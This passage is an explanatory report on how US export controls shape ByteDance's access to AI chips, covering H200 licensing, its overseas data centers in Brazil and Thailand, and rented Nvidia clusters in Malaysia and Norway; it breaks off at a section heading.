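# ByteDance's overseas computing power and its Qualcomm chip deal under US export controls

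## ByteDance's need for AI chips and the US rules that limit its supply

ByteDance is the Chinese internet company that owns TikTok. In 2026 journalists reported two ways it was seeking computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that US export controls stop it from simply buying. It was building and renting data center capacity outside China, and in late May it reportedly reached an agreement with Qualcomm, a US chip designer, on custom chips for its data centers. Press reports described both moves as ways around the controls. The controls apply to only some chips and transactions, so that description needs checking against the rules.

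### What ByteDance needs the chips for

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Beijing, and the chip controls depend on where a company is headquartered. Its largest product in China is Douyin, the short-video app on which it modeled TikTok. It also makes Doubao, one of the most widely used chatbots in China, and the AI models behind it. Its cloud division, Volcano Engine, rents computing power and access to those models to other businesses.

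The oldest of these needs is recommending videos on Douyin and TikTok. Recommendation systems usually work in stages. A model that needs little computing power first narrows an enormous stock of videos to a manageable pool, and a more demanding one then predicts how likely the user is to watch each video to the end or swipe away. The system repeats these calculations as users scroll, for more than a billion people.

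Chatbots add two other kinds of computing load, training and inference. Training produces the model. Thousands of chips, linked by fast connections, work for weeks or months on one job, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. After training ends, inference is the work of running the finished model to answer requests, and it grows with every new user. It grows faster with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, because an agent calls the model at each step and feeds it the results of earlier steps. A single instruction to an agent can take many times the computation of a chatbot reply.

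Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same thing because running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers together. Nvidia, a US company, dominates the market, partly because of its chips and partly because of the software that developers have built around them. The main alternative is a custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), designed for one customer or one kind of work. Google's tensor processing units are the best-known example. A custom chip leaves out circuits its owner does not need, so it can do its job for less money and electricity. However, it takes a long time and a lot of money to design, and it may not suit next year's models well.

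How useful an AI chip is depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data from memory, as well as its arithmetic speed. To generate each word fragment, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, which Washington and Beijing spent much of 2026 bargaining over, reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. If the model uses all its parameters for every fragment, the H200 can generate at most 48 fragments a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users each time the chip reads the parameters. Still, memory bandwidth limits inference so strongly that US regulators eventually added it to their rules alongside arithmetic speed.

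### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. They also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. Running a program on a chip over a network moves no hardware, so remote access largely did not require a license until the remote access rule of 19 November 2026.

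Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain items made entirely overseas with US technology. There are more than a dozen of these rules, and an unlicensed sale can violate them even if the item never enters the United States, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The rules are especially important for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, including Nvidia's.

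A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Requiring one is not necessarily a ban, because much depends on BIS's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants can expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its facts. The US government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy rather than the list of controlled goods, as it did in January 2026.

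Whether a chip sale needs a license depends first on the chip. The EAR's control list has an entry, numbered 3A090, for advanced AI chips, which it defines by their total processing performance (TPP) and by that performance relative to chip area. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, a step that neural networks repeat many times. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the specification sheet. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the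 highest value counts.

Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The EAR count only the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800.

The restrictions also depend on the buyer's country. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the relevant one here is D:5, the roughly twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules also cover Macau. Since 2023 they have applied a headquarters test, which classifies a company by where it or its ultimate parent is based, even if the buying subsidiary is elsewhere. If a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore orders H200s for a data center in Malaysia, the EAR treat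 the order much as they would one from Beijing.

The Entity List names individual companies, institutions and people. Selling them anything subject to the EAR typically requires a license, even chips far too weak to be covered by 3A090. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. Morgan Lewis' lawyers point out that liability is strict, so an exporter that ships to a listed party without a license has broken the rules even if it did so unknowingly.

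ByteDance does not appear to be on the Entity List. The best evidence is that the US government licensed it to buy H200s in 2026, under a rule that required each applicant to certify that no party to the sale was subject to the Entity List provisions. The restrictions on ByteDance therefore depend on its being a Chinese company and on how powerful the chips are. A US company can sell it chips that fall below the thresholds without the license it would need to sell them to Huawei, which is on the list, and this makes a deal with Qualcomm conceivable.

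### From the first chip controls to the H200 rule

BIS introduced the controls in October 2022. At first, 3A090 covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading GPUs with slower connections and few other changes, which it could legally sell to Chinese companies and did. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed criterion, which brought both chips under control, and added the headquarters test. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's, but its fast memory made it good for inference. The US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. Chinese officials then began discouraging companies from buying it.

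In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had covered China and a limited set of other countries, but this rule required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere and rationed them. It allowed close allies and the big US cloud companies far more computing power than other countries, placed caps on most of Southeast Asia, and kept arms-embargoed countries under a policy of denial. Had the rule taken effect, its caps would have limited how many chips any operator, Chinese or not, could install in a country such as Malaysia.

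The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morgan Lewis' lawyers noted that, as of February 2026, the administration had not rescinded the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. They warned companies against long-term plans that depend on non-enforcement, since this or a later administration could decide to enforce the rule.

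BIS coupled the May announcement with guidance on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, which the rationing scheme had partly addressed. It warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries. It listed warning signs, such as a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, and singled out data centers above 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny. The guidance did not prohibit renting to ByteDance, but it raised the risk for suppliers because the EAR define "knowledge" of a forbidden use to include awareness of a high probability of it. A July 2025 settlement showed that BIS meant to use the whole definition. According to Morgan Lewis, the settlement was the first of its kind and imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter that had "reason to know" of violations.

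The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025, after a summit with China's president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS published a rule to this effect in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, on 15 January. The rule kept the license requirement but changed the review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

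The H200 is well within the limit. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, is only just within it, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is well over the limit at around 36,000.

An applicant for the lenient review has a good deal to prove:

- Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users, and the total going to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.
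- A US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm the chip's performance.
- The buyer must have physical security and must screen its own customers, so that no military user or party on the Entity List gets access, whether in person or over a network.
- The seller must give BIS a list of intended cloud users from China and seven other countries, and a buyer that runs a cloud service may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone whom the application did not disclose.

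Two limits on the rule matter more for ByteDance than any of these conditions. The lenient review covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first be shipped there, where it incurs a 25% tariff on its way to China, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The review also covers only users located in China or Macau. A company headquartered in China that wants the same chip in a third country still faces the presumption of denial. On paper, ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting a license for an H200 in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

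This approach makes some sense because the United States can attach conditions to a direct sale and monitor it afterward. But it left ByteDance unable to count on licensed purchases for its own data centers abroad, which gave the company a reason to use chips owned by others there.

### How many H200s ByteDance received

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had applied for, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, which is separate from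 the Entity List.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That percentage is correct for approvals rather than deliveries. No chips had arrived by May, when Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten companies, including ByteDance. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

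By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors and depend less on American ones, and which has its own approval process for imports. It eased its position in July, when officials told ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia H200s, according to a report by the technology publication The Information cited in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to apply, stating how many chips it wanted and why, and the combined total might be fewer than 200,000. The chips were for training; for inference, officials wanted companies to put Chinese processors first. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the move as an attempt to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", with self-sufficiency still the goal.

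The Financial Times reported in August, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in the preceding weeks. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. The committee's figures for Tencent and Alibaba do not match a uniform ceiling of that size, so the 100,000 is best read as a rough indication of ByteDance's allowance. If it is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the chips Washington would let ByteDance buy had not entered mainland China.

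Chinese officials wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, a condition also described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). They told the companies that Hong Kong would be acceptable. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both the Chinese and US governments. It lies outside the mainland's customs border, so chips there do not count as mainland imports. US export controls have treated it as part of China since 2020, so chips sent there can still qualify for the lenient review, which is not available for chips sent to Singapore.

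By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Nvidia's reported sales seem too low for a stockpile that large. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may have booked much of the revenue in another quarter or not booked it yet, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people believed. Neither the article nor Nvidia's accounts give ByteDance's share of the stockpile.

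Demand on the mainland was clearly strong. By the end of October, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips, which are not eligible for lenient US export review, sold for more than 20 million yuan.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress had taken over after Huang resigned the week before. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The January rule and the licenses were still in force, but Reuters observed that the halt put the whole arrangement in doubt.

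ByteDance was already buying less powerful Nvidia chips. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. Nvidia can sell the card in China because it is less powerful than the H200.

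## What ByteDance builds and owns outside China

ByteDance can build data centers without US permission because the chip controls do not cover land, concrete or wind power. Governments including those of Brazil and Thailand have welcomed its investment. The controls apply to the delivery of advanced chips to a data center, and how they apply depends largely on who receives the chips.

### The 2026 budget

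In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from about 150 billion in 2025. More than half would go to advanced chips for training and running models, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). By May 2026 ByteDance had raised the plan by at least 25%, to more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), two people familiar with it told the South China Morning Post. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Some of the extra money will therefore buy the same hardware at a higher price. ByteDance had also set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese-made AI chips.

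Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported on 27 May that ByteDance was discussing a much larger figure for 2026, as much as $70 billion in capital spending, according to people familiar with the matter. They expected much of it to come from the roughly $50 billion of profit the company had made in 2025. The 200 billion yuan was a plan, whereas the $70 billion was the top of a preliminary range that ByteDance would review every quarter, according to *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*. In September the company was still only considering the $70 billion. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reported that it might spend $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions held up. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend about $725 billion in 2026, so even $70 billion would be well below their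 average.

Current profits would not cover $70 billion. ByteDance's net profit for the first half of 2026 fell to $20 billion as its AI spending rose, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In early September the company also lined up a dollar loan of $29.6 billion, its largest from outside China. It had sought about $20 billion, and banks offered more than $30 billion. They agreed to charge 0.68 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark US overnight rate, down from 0.85 on ByteDance's earlier offshore borrowing. The banks were still settling their shares and nobody had signed, 丁 noted. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the money was mainly for general corporate purposes, so the loan is not evidence of how much ByteDance will spend on data centers, or where.

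None of the reports on the 2026 budget divides it between China and other countries. The closest figure is from early 2025, when two people briefed on that year's plan of just over 150 billion yuan said that ByteDance would spend about half of it abroad, mainly on data centers and networking equipment, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-ByteDance plans $20 billion capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025). Half of that plan is about $10 billion. The same share of the May 2026 budget would be about $15 billion, but the share may have changed. The shift to Chinese chips, which ByteDance is more likely to install in China, would lower it, and the large new projects in Brazil and Thailand would raise it.

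### The data centers that serve TikTok

The best-documented overseas site is at Pecém, an industrial port in the northeastern Brazilian state of Ceará. Saraiva and Millard reported in *TikTok to invest more than $37 billion in Brazil data center* that TikTok announced the project in December 2025 and put its cost at more than 200 billion reais ($37.7 billion). According to fDi Intelligence's *Brazil* (2026), TikTok plans to invest up to 200 billion reais by 2035, so the figure is best read as a ceiling. The same source notes that the area is prone to drought and that the project has drawn criticism over its water use and the rights of Indigenous people.

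The first phase is much smaller, at about $10 billion. Its 20 data halls will hold about 200 megawatts of computing equipment, and cooling and other needs will bring total demand to about 300 megawatts, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动考虑扩大巴西数据中心项目*. w.media's *ByteDance begins construction of US$ 38.44 billion data center in Brazil* (2026) reported that construction had begun by July 2026 and that the site could eventually grow to almost a gigawatt. Operations should start in 2027, when it would become ByteDance's largest data center outside China.

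Omnia, the data center business of the Brazilian investment firm Patria, is constructing the building and will lease it exclusively to ByteDance, according to The Brazilian Report's *China is buying into TikTok's Brazil data center*. A Chinese state investment fund, Claifund, is acquiring an indirect stake, so the landlord would also have Chinese backing. Omnia has signed a 20-year, $2 billion contract with the wind power company Casa dos Ventos to supply the building's electricity, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Omnia, Casa dos Ventos sign $2 billion energy deal* (2026).

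The Brazilian Report gives the budget for the first phase as 11 billion reais, or $2.2 billion, far less than the $10 billion figure. The two numbers probably cover different things. According to the trade site PropNewsTime, Omnia is paying about $2.2 billion for the core infrastructure, and TikTok is paying for the servers and other computing equipment. PropNewsTime is not a strong source, and it mislabels the currency, but its account fits the other figures. If that account is right, the equipment will cost nearly $8 billion, and ByteDance itself will buy the chips.

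ByteDance says the center will support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it is not building the site to train AI models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ximenes's *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (2026). The center probably won't serve Brazil for tax reasons, since Pecém's exemptions are only for centers that export their data services. Two other projects are still in planning. ByteDance is in early talks with developers about a separate site of similar size for Brazilian customers, and it is looking for a developer for a larger second phase at Pecém, according to 金融界's *字节跳动加码拉美算力，拟扩大巴西数据中心项目* (2026).

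The statement about Pecém rules out training but not inference, which includes recommending videos. It is unclear how much of that work needs chips powerful enough to fall under the US controls. Since 19 November, Washington has required licenses for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than other countries to divert them to China, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Ximenes cites Bloomberg's view that ByteDance could avoid this requirement through an exemption for the kind of cheaper technology social media companies typically use.

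Banks had expected to complete a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia in November, but some that had already approved the credit have since reopened their internal reviews. Work at the site was continuing in early December, according to Bloomberg's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026).

The other very large project is in Thailand. In May 2026 the country's Board of Investment approved a $25 billion plan by TikTok to expand data storage and processing in Bangkok and the neighboring provinces of Samut Prakan and Chachoengsao, according to Thailand Business News' *Thai Board of Investment (BOI) approves TikTok’s $25 billion investment* (2026). The board's job is to attract investors, chiefly with tax incentives, so its approval doesn't show that any new data halls are running. The description suggests that the expansion is for TikTok's own users and data,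 although "processing" could include AI.

TikTok has been moving its European users' data into centers in Europe because regulators worry about access to it from China. It already uses centers in Ireland and Norway, in buildings that belong to other operators. It plans an additional $1.2 billion data center in Finland, which The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists among the company's foreign projects.

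### Where the capacity for AI models is

ByteDance has largely obtained its foreign capacity for developing AI models through other companies, and Malaysia is the main example. In 2024 the country's trade minister said that ByteDance would invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub there, but the capacity that journalists have since described belongs to other companies. ByteDance is a client of the Malaysian facilities of Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital backs (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, supplied by the cloud company Aolani, that ByteDance will use but neither import nor own, and a cluster planned for Indonesia that ByteDance would also rent.

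The projects under ByteDance's or TikTok's own name are officially for TikTok, while the best Nvidia chips sit in other companies' data centers. This is partly because TikTok needs servers reasonably near its users for as long as it operates, whereas a company may want a training cluster for only a few years. But ByteDance could hardly have put those chips in its own projects anyway. The 200 megawatts of computing equipment at Pecém would be enough to run around 150,000 H200s, at roughly 10 kilowatts for a server of eight. By August, ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, under licenses that did not allow it to send them to Brazil.

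### The headquarters test, step by step

Suppose a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore orders servers containing Nvidia's B200 for a data center in Thailand. Leaving aside the license requirement that began in November 2026, an exporter would have to work through the EAR roughly as follows.

1. Is the chip controlled? The B200's TPP of around 36,000 is more than seven times the main 3A090 threshold. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but a foreign direct product rule brings it under US authority anyway. Ordering whole servers makes no difference, because the EAR also control computers that contain such chips.
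2. Where is it going? Thailand is not a D:5 country. A Thai company with no Chinese parent could have bought the same servers without a license, given that the Trump administration was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.
3. Where is the buyer's headquarters? The subsidiary may have its own directors and staff in Singapore, and TikTok names the city as one of its headquarters. On this point the answer could well favor the buyer.
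4. Where is the ultimate parent's headquarters? The exporter has to follow the ownership upward, past any holding companies, to the company at the top. For ByteDance the answer is Beijing, despite the parent's Cayman Islands registration, so the sale needs a license.
5. Would BIS grant one? It reviews such applications under a presumption of denial. The more lenient review of January 2026 is only for users located in China or Macau, and the B200 is too powerful for it in any case.

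The fourth step is decisive. Without it, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, which takes a few days. The original rules of October 2022 depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a foreign subsidiary could buy chips that its parent could not import. BIS added the fourth step a year later to stop this. ByteDance may still have some Nvidia chips abroad that it bought lawfully during that year, though they would now be several generations old.

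If a local company such as Omnia bought controlled chips and handed them over to ByteDance in Brazil, the handover would be a transfer within the country, and the same test would apply to ByteDance as the recipient. The result would be different only if the local company kept the chips and sold ByteDance the use of them.

Sellers are responsible for finding out who ultimately owns a customer. BIS's May 2025 guidance lists as a warning sign a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered, or that gives an incomplete answer. Morgan Lewis' lawyers advise data centers not to rely on a customer's signed statement, because it cannot outweigh other evidence that something is wrong. They also point to General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR that forbids anyone to finance, store, use or service an item, among other things, while knowing that a violation has occurred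 or is about to. A landlord that houses unlicensed servers, or a bank that lends against them, can therefore break US law without selling a chip. This partly explains why banks ask so many questions about a data center in Ceará.

Under the test, ByteDance can still equip its own data halls with ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment, and Nvidia chips that fall below the thresholds. That may be enough for much of what TikTok does.

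Chinese AI chips are a legally risky substitute, especially outside China. In a separate document from May 2025, BIS advised that certain advanced chips on sale in China had probably needed a US license for their design and production, and that using them without authorization could violate General Prohibition 10. The Chinese government is urging ByteDance to use such chips in China, but in Brazil or Thailand the company would be relying on foreign landlords, lenders and suppliers with more to lose from a US penalty. The larger allocation for domestic chips in the 2026 budget will therefore probably help ByteDance's data centers in China more than those abroad.

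### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that exporters need a license to send advanced computing items to a company with its headquarters or parent company in mainland China or Macau, even when the buyer operates outside Chinese territory. Liu (2026) explained in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that the guidance drew intense attention because Chinese technology companies had turned to Southeast Asian data centers for the computing power to train their next models.

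The document clarified existing rules more than it added a new curb, as trade lawyers told Liu. The headquarters test had already been in force for two and a half years, and ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary needed a license for a B200 on both 30 May and 1 June.

Under the guidance, Chinese-owned buyers still needed a license. This had perhaps been unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule had required licenses almost worldwide, which made a special test for Chinese subsidiaries less important. Once the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, exporters and customers could have wondered how much of the earlier system still applied.

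A clarification can still affect how sellers behave. BIS counts "reason to know" as knowledge, so a seller that has read a plain statement about foreign subsidiaries will find it harder to claim confusion later. The guidance probably made suppliers more careful about Chinese-owned buyers in Singapore or Malaysia, including those that wanted chips below the thresholds. But the lawyers and industry insiders Liu consulted thought the consequences could be far more limited than the political reaction suggested.

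That reaction came from China's Ministry of Commerce, which accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to the headquarters test itself than to anything BIS had changed. In the example above, a factory in Taiwan makes the chips, a company in Singapore buys them and a building in Thailand houses them, yet the sale depends on BIS's approval because the buyer's owner is in Beijing. In the Chinese government's view, the United States is restricting companies for being Chinese, wherever they do business. The US government would answer that a parent in Beijing can direct its subsidiary's computers from anywhere, so their location offers little protection.

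By that reasoning, who owns the computers should matter just as little if ByteDance can use them over a network. But the guidance covered exports to Chinese-owned companies, and a company that rents computing time receives no export. ByteDance could therefore keep using B200s in Malaysia as long as someone else owned them.

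## How ByteDance rents Nvidia chips through foreign cloud companies

The largest rental plan that journalists have described in detail is in Malaysia. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a company less than three years old, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there. ByteDance would lease computing time on the chips rather than own them. Measured by TPP, the cluster would have about eight times the computing power of the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in mainland China in the summer of 2026.

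### From Nvidia's chips to ByteDance's computing time

Nvidia supplies the chips to Aivres, which assembles servers. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, according to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*. Aolani owns and operates them in Malaysia, and ByteDance uses them over a network. In this kind of lease, the customer typically copies its data and software to the cluster, runs its training jobs and copies the finished model out. The owner handles electricity, cooling and repairs. The industry calls companies that specialize in renting out AI chips "neoclouds".

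The servers are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Each one is a full rack containing 72 B200 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Very fast connections let the 72 GPUs work almost as if they were a single chip, which is a great help in training large models. The reported figures for the plan work out as follows:

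- 500 racks × 72 chips = 36,000 chips
- $2.5 billion ÷ 500 racks = $5 million per rack
- $2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 chips = about $69,400 per chip

The Journal's sources expected the hardware to cost more than $2.5 billion, so the two prices are minimums. The price per chip includes a share of everything else in the rack, so it is higher than the price of a B200 alone. An NVL72 rack draws at least 120 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would need at least 60 megawatts, nearly a third of the computing load planned for the first phase at Pecém.

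ByteDance wanted the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet rising global customer demand, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Its AI products include the chatbot Dola and the video generator Seedance, and it had five of the world's 50 most popular consumer AI apps in a January 2026 ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ByteDance would therefore have a use for tens of thousands of chips abroad even if it never brought a model trained on them back to China.

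*Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List over allegations that it had supplied the Chinese military. Aivres itself is not on the list, and because it is based in California, Nvidia can sell it chips there without exporting them. The servers are exported when they leave for Malaysia, and by then the buyer is Aolani.

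### Aolani and the question of who pays

A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The only investor The Decoder names is K3 Ventures, a venture capital firm in Singapore. Aolani is one of Nvidia's top-tier cloud partners, which gives it early access to new chips. It has leased servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. These servers use H100s, from the generation of Nvidia chips before Blackwell.

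Aolani told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, so the planned cluster would cost at least 25 times as much. Tom's Hardware noted that it was not completely clear who was funding the expansion, although the first payments had reportedly been made. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* states that ByteDance planned to put in the $2.5 billion. This is probably a misreading, because in the other accounts $2.5 billion is the cost of hardware that Aolani would buy.

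Who pays for the racks could affect whether the deal is legal. If ByteDance paid for them and received rights over them, the lease would start to resemble a purchase, which would need a US license. Paying in advance for computing time, as large cloud customers often do, would not by itself have that effect.

A smaller ByteDance lease suggests how a young company could finance such an expansion. Nscale, a British neocloud, rents B200s in Glomfjord, Norway, to Spring, a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, found the contract in documents Nscale filed with US regulators for a planned stock market listing. A $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent, finances 2,304 of the chips. The loan agreement names the contract with Spring, but neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus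 mentions ByteDance.

The Norwegian loan comes to about $46,000 per chip. Lenders in this business usually rely on both the customer's payments and the chips' resale value. A long contract with a customer as profitable as ByteDance could plausibly let Aolani borrow far more than its own size would justify.

It was trying to borrow in November 2026. That month, The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reported that, after the US announced its remote access rule, lenders had stopped work on a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use remotely. The Singaporean bank DBS was the lead arranger, and five lenders were discussing pulling out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal. The loan would have covered less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion, and it may have been for a different set of chips.

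Nvidia is also helping to finance Aolani. In a September press release, Aolani announced a collaboration with Nvidia that includes revenue sharing and credit support, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure* (2026). Credit support generally means the stronger company promises to cover some of the weaker one's obligations if it cannot pay. Nvidia therefore has a financial interest in Aolani's rental business beyond selling it chips.

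### How much was running by late 2026

The same press release puts a rough upper limit on how much of the Malaysian plan Aolani had carried out. Aolani expected to deploy 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000, which implies that it already had about 26,000 installed or on order in September 2026. Even if all of those had been B200s for ByteDance, the cluster would have been about 10,000 chips short of the 36,000 in the Journal's report.

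The real number was probably lower, because the 26,000 presumably include the older H100s and other companies use some of the chips. Aolani told Reuters in March that ByteDance would be one of many customers, according to Engadget. In September, Aolani announced that it was supplying FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani and FriendliAI Partner to Advance AI Inference at Scale* (2026).

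Aolani seems to have had enough data center space. It had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), which would be enough for 500 NVL72 racks. In October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts there, to start operating in the second half of 2027. Letters of intent are usually not binding, so the 500 megawatts are best treated as a goal.

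The Philippine site is closer to completion. Its first phase is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will have more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, an improved version of Blackwell, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *YCO Cloud and Aolani partner to deliver one of the first NVIDIA* (2026). Aolani and its local partner say the site will serve government bodies, Filipino businesses and global AI companies, but they do not name ByteDance.

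The H100s are the only Aolani chips that ByteDance is known to have used. By the fall of 2026, it could have had anywhere from zero to roughly 26,000 B200s in Malaysia.

### Leases in Indonesia, Norway and Iceland

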